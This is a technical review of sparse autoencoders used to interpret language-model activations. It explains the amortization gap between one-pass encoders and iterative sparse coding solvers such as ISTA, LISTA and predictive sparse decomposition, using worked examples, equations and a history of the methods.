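# The Amortization Gap in Sparse Autoencoders: One-Pass Encoders Compared with Full Sparse Inference

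## Sparse inference and the encoder that approximates it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each layer of a language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and a few thousand in larger models. An SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Its encoder selects the directions and their weights in one pass, using a matrix multiplication and a cutoff. Sparse coding, an older technique with roots in computational neuroscience, finds the same kind of description by solving a separate optimization problem for each vector. The encoder needs much less computation but can miss the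 best description, and the amortization gap is the resulting loss in quality.

Reading an activation vector one entry at a time works badly if the network has more features (interpretable properties of the input) than the vector has entries. The superposition hypothesis holds that this is usually the case. Each feature has its own direction, and the vector is the sum of the directions of the features present. These directions overlap because there are more than M of them, and only M mutually perpendicular directions fit in M dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) points out that exponentially many directions fit if small overlaps are allowed. The overlaps do little harm as long as few features are present together.

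In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The vectors for the first two added up to roughly the vector for the third. Ten further examples supported the result, while adding up the raw pixels did not work. This is evidence, from few images, that features combine by addition, but it does not show whether there are more features than dimensions.

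### The sparse coding problem

Collect the directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary. Each column $d_j$ is an atom and has length 1. The task is to write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx Dz = \sum_j z_j d_j ,$$

where $z$, the sparse code, is a list of coefficients of which almost all are zero. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form the support of the code, and their number is its L0. With more atoms than dimensions there are infinitely many exact solutions, so reconstruction alone cannot settle which features are present. Sparsity has to do that.

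Three atoms in a plane are enough to show the difficulty. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ have length 1 and stand 120 degrees apart, so that any two have an inner product of −0.5 and all three sum to zero. Take

$$x = 0.4\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 .$$

Because the atoms sum to zero, the same point is also $0.6\,d_2 - 0.4\,d_3$, and also $-0.6\,d_1 - 1.0\,d_3$, besides endless combinations of all three. If the coefficients may not be negative and at most two of them may be active, only one answer survives, the code (0.4, 1.0, 0). (O'Neill and colleagues picture their own argument with the same proportions: three sources, two dimensions, at most two active.)

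This dictionary is well made, in that no other arrangement of three atoms in a plane would overlap less. The usual measure of overlap is coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, which is 0.5 here. Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey (2021), in *Reframing Neural Networks*, give the known lower bound on coherence for a given number of atoms and dimensions. For three atoms in a plane, that bound is exactly 0.5.

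There are two standard ways to turn the wish for sparsity into an objective. One caps the number of active atoms:

$$\min_z \ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k .$$

This fixed-L0 form has the plainer meaning, but solving it exactly can require a search over supports. The example has three pairs to try. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the size that Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used on one language model, has about 134 million pairs, and realistic codes have many more than two active atoms. The common alternative charges for the total size of the coefficients in place of their number:

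$$\min_z \ \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity is penalized relative to error. This L1 form is convex, so a method that moves downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Unlike the cap, the penalty also shrinks every active coefficient toward zero. In the example, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and non-negative coefficients, the minimizer is (0.3, 0.9, 0), which has the right atoms but makes each of their coefficients 0.1 too small. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.2, the minimizer drops $d_1$.

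The "optimal" code of the L1 form is optimal only for the specified penalty, and it may not be the code that produced the data. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) explain the statistical interpretation in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. If $x$ is a sparse sum plus Gaussian noise, and codes become exponentially less probable as their penalty grows, then the minimizer is the most probable code given $x$. If the data violate those assumptions, even a perfect solver returns the code that is most probable under them.

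Everything above assumes that the dictionary is known. When it is not, sparse coding alternates between solving for the codes of many vectors and adjusting $D$ to reduce the remaining error. The length of the atoms must be limited, because otherwise lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes to match would lower the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

### Solving for one input at a time

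The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, is the standard solver for the L1 form. It begins with the code $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats two operations. A gradient step takes what the current code leaves unexplained, $x - Dz^{(t)}$, measures its inner product with every atom, and moves each coefficient by a multiple $\eta$ of that number. A shrinkage step then subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from each coefficient and sets whatever has fallen below zero to zero. (That is the version for non-negative codes. With signed codes the subtraction works on the absolute value.) In one line,

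$$z^{(t+1)} = \max\!\big(0,\ z^{(t)} + \eta D^{\top}(x - Dz^{(t)}) - \eta\lambda\big).$$

Because the problem is convex, the iteration converges to a global optimum if the step size is suitable. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the rate of convergence follows from standard theory. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\eta = 1$, the example passes through (0, 0.75, 0), (0.225, 0.75, 0) and (0.225, 0.8625, 0) as it converges to (0.3, 0.9, 0). FISTA, the fast version, uses the same shrinkage and adds a momentum term, which carries part of the previous movement into the next step.

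Matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that suits the fixed-L0 form. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* as follows.

1. Start with an empty code and let the residual, the part still unexplained, be $x$ itself.
2. Compute the inner product of the residual with every atom and pick the atom with the largest one.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient.
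4. Subtract the same multiple of the atom from the residual, and return to step 2.

After each round the residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked, and its length never grows. On the example the algorithm runs like this:

| Round | Atom picked | Amount added | Code so far | Inner products with the new residual | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0, 0) | −0.1, 0.8, −0.7 | 0.76 |
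| 1 | $d_2$ | 0.8 | (0, 0.8, 0) | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.12 |
| 2 | $d_1$ | 0.3 | (0.3, 0.8, 0) | 0, 0.15, −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 3 | $d_2$ | 0.15 | (0.3, 0.95, 0) | 0.075, 0, −0.075 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | $d_1$ | 0.075 | (0.375, 0.95, 0) | 0, 0.0375, −0.0375 | 0.0019 |

The additions keep halving, and the code converges to (0.4, 1.0, 0). The number of rounds can exceed the L0 because the algorithm can return to an atom it has already used. Here, four rounds use two atoms. Step 2 selects the atom with the largest signed inner product. If it used absolute values instead, which suits signed codes, $d_1$ and $d_3$ would tie in round 2, and picking $d_3$ would introduce a negative coefficient.

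Matching pursuit converges slowly here because the two atoms overlap, so each subtraction of $d_1$ disturbs the fit along $d_2$. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by making the residual perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far, whereas plain matching pursuit makes it perpendicular only to the latest one, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains. It finishes the example in two rounds. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) runs sparse coding as a network with one unit per atom. Each unit receives the inner product of its atom with $x$ and is inhibited by active units whose atoms overlap its own.

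### The encoder as the first step of a solver

An SAE replaces the solver with a trained function. In its usual form it has a one-layer encoder and a linear decoder:

$$z = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c .$$

$W$ is the encoder matrix. Each latent, or unit of the SAE, has an encoder direction, which is a row of $W$, and a decoder direction in $D$. The vectors $b$ and $c$ are biases, and many SAEs also subtract $c$ from $x$ before encoding. The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse. It can be ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged; or TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ together by gradient descent on the reconstruction error, plus a sparsity penalty when $\sigma$ does not fix the L0. The decoder matrix is the dictionary, so an SAE and a sparse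 coding solver can share $D$ and differ only in how they find $z$.

The two are closer relatives than the formulas suggest. Put $z^{(0)} = 0$ into the ISTA update and the reconstruction term vanishes, leaving

$$z^{(1)} = \max(0,\ \eta D^{\top}x - \eta\lambda).$$

That step is a one-layer ReLU encoder with $W = \eta D^{\top}$ and a bias of $-\eta\lambda$ on every latent. Murdock and colleagues state this equivalence explicitly and add that the single step gives the exact solution when the atoms are orthogonal. TopK encoders have a similar origin. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) presents keeping the $k$ largest inner products as the first support estimate of an iterative thresholding algorithm, which would then refit the coefficients and estimate the support again.

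In the example, the one-step version computes the inner products of $x$ with the three atoms, which are −0.1, 0.8 and −0.7. A ReLU encoder with tied weights ($W = D^{\top}$) and no bias then returns (0, 0.8, 0). This code gives $d_2$ four fifths of its true coefficient and omits $d_1$. The true coefficient of $d_1$ is 0.4, but its inner product with $x$ is negative because $d_2$ has a larger coefficient and points partly the other way. JumpReLU with any threshold between 0 and 0.8 gives the same code. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 0.8 and −0.1. These happen to belong to the right pair of atoms, but the coefficient for $d_1$ has the wrong sign. If TopK ranks by absolute value, it keeps $d_3$ instead of $d_1$.

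The error has a simple form. For a code $z$ that generates $x$ exactly, the inner products are

$$D^{\top}x = z + (D^{\top}D - I)z .$$

The first term is the code and the second is the interference between overlapping atoms. In the example the code is (0.4, 1.0, 0) and the interference is (−0.5, −0.2, −0.7), which is larger than the signal for $d_1$. The encoder sees only the sum. From its second step on, ISTA can estimate the interference from the code it already has and take it out. With $\eta = 1$, the value for atom $j$ before shrinkage is

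$$d_j^{\top}x \;-\; \sum_{i \ne j} (d_j^{\top}d_i)\, z_i^{(t)} .$$

After a first step that gave (0, 0.8, 0), this is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 for $d_1$, so the missing atom becomes active. With no penalty and a step size of 1, ISTA passes through the same codes as in the table above, starting with the tied encoder's output.

This correction is called explaining away, a name that fits best when the atoms overlap positively. Suppose one atom is active with coefficient 1 and a second, absent atom has an inner product of 0.5 with it. The second atom's inner product with $x$ is then 0.5, and a plain ReLU encoder switches it on. A solver lowers the estimate because the first atom already accounts for that inner product. (In the 120-degree example all overlaps are negative, so the same term raises an estimate that was too low.) Murdock and colleagues show the ordinary case of positive overlap in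 a figure where the feed-forward code has many spurious active components and the optimized code uses far fewer. *A network of spiking neurons for computing sparse representations* (2012) attributes the effect to inhibitory connections between units, which supply $-D^{\top}D$, while connections from the input supply $D^{\top}x$. A one-layer encoder has no connections between latents, so no latent's value depends on the others. TopK compares latents to select which values to keep, but it does not adjust those values for overlap.

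A trained encoder has more freedom than the first step of ISTA. Its matrix $W$ need not equal $D^{\top}$, and training can adjust each encoder direction to reduce interference from atoms that commonly occur with its own. Other weights would give the right code for this $x$ but fail on other pairs. O'Neill and colleagues prove that no one-layer encoder of this kind gets every such code right. Adding layers relaxes this limit, and the oldest way to add them is to build a network whose successive layers copy several ISTA steps.

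### Two quantities under one name

Statisticians call it amortized inference when one trained function, shared by all inputs, predicts what a solver would otherwise compute separately for each. The cost of training spreads over every later use. Mencattini and colleagues define the price formally. Write $\mathcal{L}(z; x, D)$ for the sparse coding loss, error plus penalty, and $f$ for the encoder. Then the amortization gap on input $x$ is

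$$\Delta(x) \;=\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x); x, D\big) \;-\; \min_{z}\, \mathcal{L}(z; x, D) \;\ge\; 0 ,$$

and the gap on a dataset is the average of this over its vectors. The dictionary is the same in both terms. No true code appears anywhere, so in principle one can compute the gap for any trained SAE, on real activations, by running a good solver on its decoder.

In the example, with $\lambda = 0.05$, the tied encoder's code (0, 0.8, 0) has a loss of 0.10, of which 0.06 is error and 0.04 is penalty. The minimum loss is 0.065, at (0.3, 0.9, 0), so the gap is 0.035. The true code's loss of 0.07 is also slightly above the minimum.

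The gap also depends on the required sparsity. With a cap of two active atoms and no penalty, it is 0.06. With a cap of one, it is zero, because 0.8 of $d_2$ is the best single-atom description of $x$. In the L1 form, the gap is also zero for any $\lambda$ from 0.2 up to 0.8, since a tied encoder with bias $-\lambda$ returns the exact minimizer, although both the encoder and the solver miss $d_1$. A reported amortization gap therefore means little without the penalty or L0 used to measure it.

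Many experiments instead measure how well a method recovers the codes that generated the data. This requires synthetic data, where the experimenter drew the codes and so knows them. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between true and inferred coefficients after matching the learned latents to the true ones. A perfect score is 1. The recovery gap is the difference in such a score between two complete methods, such as an SAE and a sparse coding algorithm that each learned its own dictionary. It combines errors in inference with errors in the dictionary.

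A solver can have an amortization gap of zero and still produce the wrong code. Suppose training had produced a dictionary with every atom reversed, $-d_1$, $-d_2$ and $-d_3$. An exact solver given that dictionary represents $x$ as 0.6 of the first reversed atom plus 1.0 of the third. Reconstruction is perfect, two atoms are active, and the formula above gives an amortization gap of zero. The code is still wrong, and relabelling the atoms would not fix it. Better inference would not help either, because the solver is already exact. Whenever $d_1$ and $d_2$ occur together, the third reversed atom takes the larger of their two coefficients, so it tracks neither of them.

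Papers on SAEs use "amortization gap" for both quantities, sometimes in the same paper. O'Neill and colleagues introduce it as the difference between the code an SAE's encoder predicts and the optimal code an unconstrained algorithm might find, which is close to the formal definition. Their experiments score methods by MCC against the true codes. In some experiments, every method uses the true dictionary, so differences in score come from inference. In others, each method learns its own dictionary, and the difference is a recovery gap.

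Barin-Pacela and colleagues likewise describe the amortization gap as a difference in how accurately two approaches recover the true code. They compare SAEs with a sparse coding method that learns its own dictionary, and report that more training data does not close the gap. They then freeze the SAE's dictionary, replace the encoder with FISTA, find little improvement in recovery, and conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. These findings seem to conflict only if "amortization gap" has a single meaning. The first comparison measures a recovery gap, and the second indicates that inference accounts for little of it in their setting. Even the second comparison does not measure $\Delta$, because it scores recovery, and on a poor dictionary a solver can lower the loss considerably without getting closer to the true code.

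Some of the disagreement over whether encoders cause the faults of SAEs comes from these two uses of "amortization gap". A claim that the gap is large may rest on losses under one shared dictionary or on correlations under two different ones, and only the losses under a shared dictionary isolate the encoder's share of the loss. In language models, researchers can measure the amortization gap directly, but nobody knows the true codes behind real activations, so they can only measure recovery indirectly, such as by how well a classifier trained on the codes performs.

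## Networks trained to predict sparse codes, 2008 to 2018

Computer vision researchers had to deal with slow sparse inference well before interpretability researchers did. By the late 2000s, many of them fed sparse codes to object classifiers. To produce the codes, a solver described each small image patch as a sum of a few learned atoms, most of which looked like short edges. One 2008 recognition system computed a code at each of 128 × 128 positions in every image, so it had to solve more than 16,000 optimization problems before it could classify the image. A network that predicted the codes in one pass would make such systems fast enough for real-time use.

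### Predictive sparse decomposition

Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained such a network together with its dictionary and called the method predictive sparse decomposition (PSD). Their encoder had one layer,

$$F(x) = G\tanh(Wx + b),$$

where tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1 and the diagonal matrix $G$ rescales the results. The training loss was

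$$\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 + \alpha\|z - F(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The first two terms are the usual sparse coding objective, up to a factor of one half on the error. The third charges the code for departing from the encoder's prediction. For each training patch the algorithm alternated two steps:

1. Hold the encoder and dictionary fixed and minimize the loss over $z$ by gradient descent, starting from $F(x)$.
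2. Hold that $z$ fixed, take one gradient step on the encoder and dictionary, and rescale the atoms to length 1.

The third term pulls the encoder toward the optimized code and also pulls the code toward what the encoder can produce. If several codes explain a patch about equally well, the optimization favors the one the encoder can predict, and the dictionary adapts to codes of that kind.

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the encoder's limits affect the dictionary. At $\alpha = 0$ the dictionary comes from plain sparse coding and the encoder trains separately. As $\alpha$ grows without bound, $z$ has to equal $F(x)$ and the model becomes a sparse autoencoder. The main difference between PSD and a modern SAE is that PSD still optimized the code for every training input, with the encoder's output as a starting point and a soft constraint, whereas an SAE uses that output as the code throughout.

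Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ in their reported experiments. They mention, without giving figures, that the autoencoder limit produced good features when the code was about as long as the input, and that a finite $\alpha$ produced better ones when the code was much longer. SAEs on language models usually have codes much longer than the input, so the same may be true of them, but the remark concerns image patches and a tanh encoder, which never outputs exact zeros.

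On 20,000 test patches of 9 × 9 pixels, with 64 atoms, the encoder's predictions matched the codes from an exact L1 solver with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 3.1 decibels, which means the error had about half the variance of the codes. A second encoder, trained separately to imitate the exact solver, reached 3.2 decibels, so joint training does not explain the first encoder's poor accuracy.

The encoder was more than 100 times faster than the exact solver, and more than 800 times faster at the sparsity setting that gave the best accuracy, without reducing recognition accuracy. On Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs, the system classified 53% of test images correctly after training on 30 images per class. At equal measured sparsity, the predicted codes did better than the exact ones, although the paper treats differences within 1% as insignificant. On MNIST's handwritten digits,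 PSD had the worst reconstruction error of the methods compared but the best classification accuracy.

In a test on video patches, the encoder's coefficients changed sign less often from one frame to the next than the exact solver's, with thresholds chosen so that both methods had equally many zeros. When atoms overlap, a slight change in the input can shift weight from one atom to another in the exact solution, and a smooth encoder damps such shifts. A classifier may gain more from that stability than it loses from the error in the codes.

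### LISTA: a few steps of a solver, with learned weights

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, considered PSD's approximations crude and attributed this to two properties of the encoder. Its tanh is steep near zero, which makes it hard to produce coefficients close to zero. Its single layer also cannot explain away, so one edge activates every filter of similar orientation.

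Their remedy was to give the encoder the form of a solver. Multiplying out the ISTA update gives

$$z^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{shrink}_\theta\big(W_e x + S z^{(t)}\big), \qquad W_e = \tfrac{1}{L}D^{\top}, \quad S = I - \tfrac{1}{L}D^{\top}D, \quad \theta = \tfrac{\lambda}{L}.$$

Here $1/L$ is the step size, and $L$ is at least the largest eigenvalue of $D^{\top}D$. $\mathrm{shrink}_\theta$ is the signed form of the shrinkage step. The off-diagonal entries of $S$ are the negated inner products of pairs of atoms, divided by $L$, and they implement explaining away.

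In learned ISTA, or LISTA, the recurrence stays as it is but runs for a fixed number of steps $T$, and training sets $W_e$, $S$ and the thresholds $\theta$. Laid out step by step, the computation is a feed-forward network whose layers share the same $S$. (Other solvers can be unrolled too, including matching pursuit, as SAE researchers did from 2025.)

Gregor and LeCun first learned a dictionary by ordinary sparse coding and froze it. They computed the optimal code $z^*$ of each training patch with coordinate descent, a solver that updates one coefficient at a time, and trained their network, LISTA, to minimize $\tfrac12\|z^* - f(x)\|_2^2$. Backpropagation carries the error from the last step to the first and adds up each step's contribution to the gradient of the shared $S$. Unlike LISTA, an SAE has no solver-computed target codes and learns from reconstruction error.

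The test used patches of 10 × 10 pixels, with dictionaries of 100 and 400 atoms. The errors reported by Gregor and LeCun are squared distances between predicted and optimal codes:

| Dictionary | One layer, tanh (as in PSD) | One layer, shrinkage | LISTA, one iteration | LISTA, three | LISTA, seven | FISTA, one iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 atoms | 8.6 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 21 |
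| 400 atoms | 10.7 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 | 22 |

Replacing tanh with shrinkage in the one-layer encoder removed more than half of the error, and one round of learned inhibition, a single LISTA iteration, halved what remained. FISTA needed 18 iterations to match that single iteration with a dictionary of 100 atoms, and 35 with 400. The larger dictionary was also harder for LISTA, which after seven iterations had reduced the error to about a sixth of the one-layer encoder's with 100 atoms, but only to a third with 400.

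Setting about 80% of the entries of the inhibition matrix $S$ to zero raised the one-iteration error only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

These figures measure distance between codes, and two quite different codes can have nearly the same loss, so they are not amortization gaps as the previous section defined them. The authors also qualify the comparison with FISTA, which works on any input, while LISTA has to do well only on inputs like those it trained on. They warn that running the trained network for more steps than it trained with will not necessarily bring it to the optimal code.

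They applied the same idea to coordinate descent and used the codes to classify MNIST digits. With codes for whole images, the classification error was 2.65% for the one-layer encoder, 2.32% for ten learned steps, 2.15% for the fully converged solver, and 5.24% for ordinary coordinate descent stopped after ten steps. With codes for overlapping patches, the errors were 1.66%, 1.42%, 1.33% and 1.58% in the same order, and the converged solver took about 18 times as much computing time as the ten learned steps. The researchers regard differences under 0.1 percentage points as insignificant. Exact codes were therefore slightly better for this task, in contrast to the Caltech result, but ten learned steps gave most of the improvement over the one-layer encoder.

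### What can be fixed in advance and what must be learned

For several years nobody could explain why so few learned steps were enough. Moreau and Bruna (2016) gave an early explanation based on the structure of $D^{\top}D$. They showed that LISTA can converge faster than ISTA but still sublinearly, so each further step removes a smaller fraction of the remaining error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, obtained a stronger result for networks in which each layer $k$ has its own threshold $\theta^k$ and its own matrices $W_1^k$ and $W_2^k$, replacing $W_e$ and $S$. They trained their networks to predict the true code $z^*$ that generated the input, whereas Gregor and LeCun trained theirs to predict the minimizer of the L1 objective, whose coefficients are shrunk by the penalty.

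Their first theorem restricts the weights. Suppose the layers' outputs converge to the true code for every sufficiently sparse, noiseless input $x = Dz^*$. A late layer must then return $z^*$ when it receives $z^*$, which for the active coefficients requires

$$(W_2 + W_1 D - I)\,z^* = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(z^*).$$

Doubling $z^*$ doubles the left side and leaves the right side as it was. Both sides must therefore vanish in the limit, so that $\theta^k \to 0$ and $W_2^k \to I - W_1^k D$. The second matrix follows from the first, and a layer simplifies to

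$$z^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{shrink}_{\theta^k}\big(z^{(k)} + (W^k)^{\top}(x - Dz^{(k)})\big).$$

This is an ISTA step with a learned matrix in place of a multiple of $D$. In simulations with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, a 16-layer network of this restricted form was as accurate as the unrestricted one at the final layer and more accurate at the intermediate layers.

The second theorem states that, for sufficiently sparse codes, there are weights and thresholds with

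$$\|z^{(k)} - z^*\|_2 \le sB\,e^{-ck} + C\sigma,$$

where $s$ is the largest number of active atoms, $B$ the largest coefficient and $\sigma$ a bound on the noise. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the dictionary and on $s$. Without noise the bound shrinks by the same factor at every layer, which is what linear convergence means. ISTA's rate is of order $1/k$ and FISTA's $1/k^2$ until the support settles, and both approach the shrunken minimizer. A large penalty speeds ISTA up but makes its final answer less accurate. A network avoids this trade-off by starting with high thresholds and lowering them from layer to layer. The theorem guarantees only that good parameters exist, but the trained networks in the simulations did show the exponential decline.

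Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, found that the matrix need not be learned either. They compute one matrix $W$ for all layers from the dictionary alone, by solving

$$\min_W \|W^{\top}D\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_m^{\top}d_m = 1 \ \text{ for every atom } m .$$

The constraint gives each column of $W$ an inner product of 1 with its own atom, and the objective keeps the inner products with all other atoms small overall. Training then sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer, or 32 numbers for 16 layers, compared with about two million in the coupled network of Chen and colleagues. Training took 6 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about an hour and a half for the coupled network, and accuracy was comparable.

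In the proof, let $\tilde\mu$ be the smallest achievable value of the largest response to a wrong atom. The interference at an absent atom is then at most $\tilde\mu$ times the sum of the absolute errors in the network's estimate. A threshold just above this level, scaled by the step size, keeps every absent atom at zero, and it can fall as the estimate improves. Suitable thresholds have to come from data because they depend on how large and how numerous the coefficients tend to be, which can't be determined from the dictionary. Liu and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, networks that keep absent atoms at zero converge no faster than linearly, with high probability.

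The guarantee covers only very sparse codes, because it requires $s < (1 + 1/\tilde\mu)/2$. For 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, $\tilde\mu$ is at least about 0.045, so the guarantee allows at most 11 active atoms. The networks still worked in the simulations, which had about 50 active atoms. For the previous section's three atoms at 120 degrees, $\tilde\mu$ is 0.5, and the condition excludes even two active atoms. The theorems thus explain how unrolled networks can succeed but do not establish when these networks fail.

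A change of dictionary is a more practical problem, because a trained network depends on the dictionary it was fitted to, whereas ISTA and FISTA use whichever one they are given. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the dictionary, with a standard deviation of up to 0.02 or 0.03 per entry, where entries are typically about 0.06 in size. Even with perturbed dictionaries in their training data, the ordinary learned networks did worse than untrained FISTA. A version with a second network, which computes a new $W$ for each perturbed dictionary, did better than FISTA within the range of noise it had trained on. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) extends this approach with a solver that takes both the signal and the dictionary as input. An SAE's dictionary changes at every training step, so an encoder fitted to one version would soon be out of date. Joint training, as in PSD, updates the encoder and dictionary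 together.

### The amortization gap in variational autoencoders

The vocabulary of amortization comes from another line of research. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a probabilistic model whose decoder turns a code into a distribution over data. Its encoder returns a distribution $q$ over the codes that could have produced $x$, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates. Because calculating the exact log-probability $\log p(x)$ takes too much computation, training maximizes a lower bound $\mathcal{L}[q]$ on it. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, credit the word "amortized" to a 2014 paper by Gershman and Goodman, and "amortization gap" to Krishnan and colleagues and to Cremer and colleagues.

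Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the total shortfall into two parts. With $q^*$ as the best distribution of the permitted kind for one particular input,

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}} .$$

An approximation gap arises, for example, when the distribution has two peaks, because no Gaussian fits it. The encoder may also fail to return the best Gaussian available, which causes the amortization gap. If we replace the distribution with a single code and the bound with the negative of the sparse coding loss, the amortization gap becomes the $\Delta(x)$ of the previous section.

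To measure the parts of the gap, Cremer and colleagues kept the trained decoder, optimized $q$ separately for each of up to 1,000 training images, and estimated $\log p(x)$ by sampling. With Gaussian encoders, amortization accounted for 1.34 of 2.77 nats (units of natural-log probability) on MNIST, 4.22 of 7.28 on a dataset of clothing images, and 37.47 of 52.22 on simplified colour photographs. Amortization's share was larger on harder datasets. Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 nats on MNIST and 3.09 on the clothing images.

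Those wider encoders were trained with new decoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoder. Another experiment isolates it by fitting a new encoder to a frozen decoder. The decoder came from a VAE trained on MNIST with an encoder that had two hidden layers, and the new encoder had none. With the new encoder, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91 nats. This purely linear encoder had to invert a nonlinear decoder, which is harder than what an SAE encoder does, since an SAE's decoder is linear. The size of the gap therefore does not carry over to SAEs, but the method of fixing the decoder and comparing encoders against per-input optimization does.

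Marino and colleagues tried to close the gap much as LISTA does. Their network takes the gradient of the bound at its current estimate, returns a better estimate, and repeats. They show that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary encoder is the one-step case, just as a one-layer ReLU encoder can be the first step of ISTA. With the decoder architecture unchanged, the iterative version lowered the negative log-likelihood from 84.14 to 83.84 nats on MNIST, and from 5.823 to 5.64 bits per input dimension on colour photographs. It was trained with 16 steps and remained stable over hundreds, but it required more computation per input.

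A smaller gap on the training data is not always an improvement. The larger encoder that Cremer and colleagues tested overfitted. On held-out images, its bound was clearly worse than that of a model with a more flexible $q$, although the two models assigned those images similar probability. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends deliberately limiting the encoder's capacity to keep both encoder and decoder from overfitting.

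The decoder also adapts to the inference method used in training. Cremer and colleagues found that the true distribution over codes is closer to a Gaussian in a VAE trained with Gaussian approximations than in one trained with flexible approximations. They give this as one reason the approximation gap was often smaller than the amortization gap. Similarly, the third term of the PSD loss pushes the dictionary toward codes that the encoder can predict. A gap measured on a finished model doesn't include any loss in decoder quality caused by adapting to the encoder during training, so a small amortization gap does not prove that the encoder did not harm the model.

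## Why language-model autoencoders use one-layer encoders, and what deeper ones find, 2023 to 2026

By 2018, research on unrolled solvers had shown that a few extra encoder layers can remove much of the error in a predicted sparse code. The researchers who brought SAEs to language models in 2023 still chose one-layer encoders, partly to save computation. Some also suspected that a better encoder might be worse for studying the language model, because it could find features that the model itself cannot detect.

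### Cheap enough for billions of vectors

Two papers from the autumn of 2023 set the pattern. Both followed *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who had generated artificial activation vectors from features they chose and used an SAE to look for those features.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used the tied ReLU encoder of the three-atom example, with a learned bias for each latent. They tied the weights because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that defines it. Tying also halved the memory needed and gave each feature a single direction to interpret. Training on 5 to 50 million activation vectors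 took less than an hour on one graphics card. In the main text, they did not argue that a stronger encoder would do harm.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did make that argument in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They studied a transformer with a single layer, made up of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of the MLP's 512 neurons. They used 8 billion activation vectors because the features looked sharper and easier to interpret when the SAE had seen more data.

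Each ISTA step multiplies by the dictionary and by its transpose, so for each of the 8 billion vectors, 100 steps can take as much compute as 200 passes through a one-layer encoder. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic dictionary learning methods and found that the standard ones overfitted badly. They chose the SAE, which they call a "weak dictionary learning algorithm", because it scales easily to very large datasets and because the iterative methods might be "too strong".

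### The worry that a solver is too strong

Bricken and colleagues present the second reason as a concern and support it in a few sentences.

1. Iterative dictionary learning might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot access.
2. Exact compressed sensing, which means finding the sparsest code behind a lower-dimensional vector, is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), and the network is certainly not doing it.
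3. An SAE is very similar in architecture to the model's MLP layers, so it should be about as good as they are at recovering features from superposition.
4. An SAE is therefore the more suitable tool.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that a feature the model cannot access is of no use in explaining the model.

The NP-hardness argument is weaker than it seems because, as Bricken and colleagues themselves note, dictionary learning methods usually solve a relaxed problem or search greedily, and neither requires solving an NP-hard problem. A LISTA network, for example, approximates solutions of the L1 form in a handful of layers, and a language model with dozens of layers has room for a computation of that kind. So although the language model cannot do exact compressed sensing, it might still be able to do what ISTA does in five steps.

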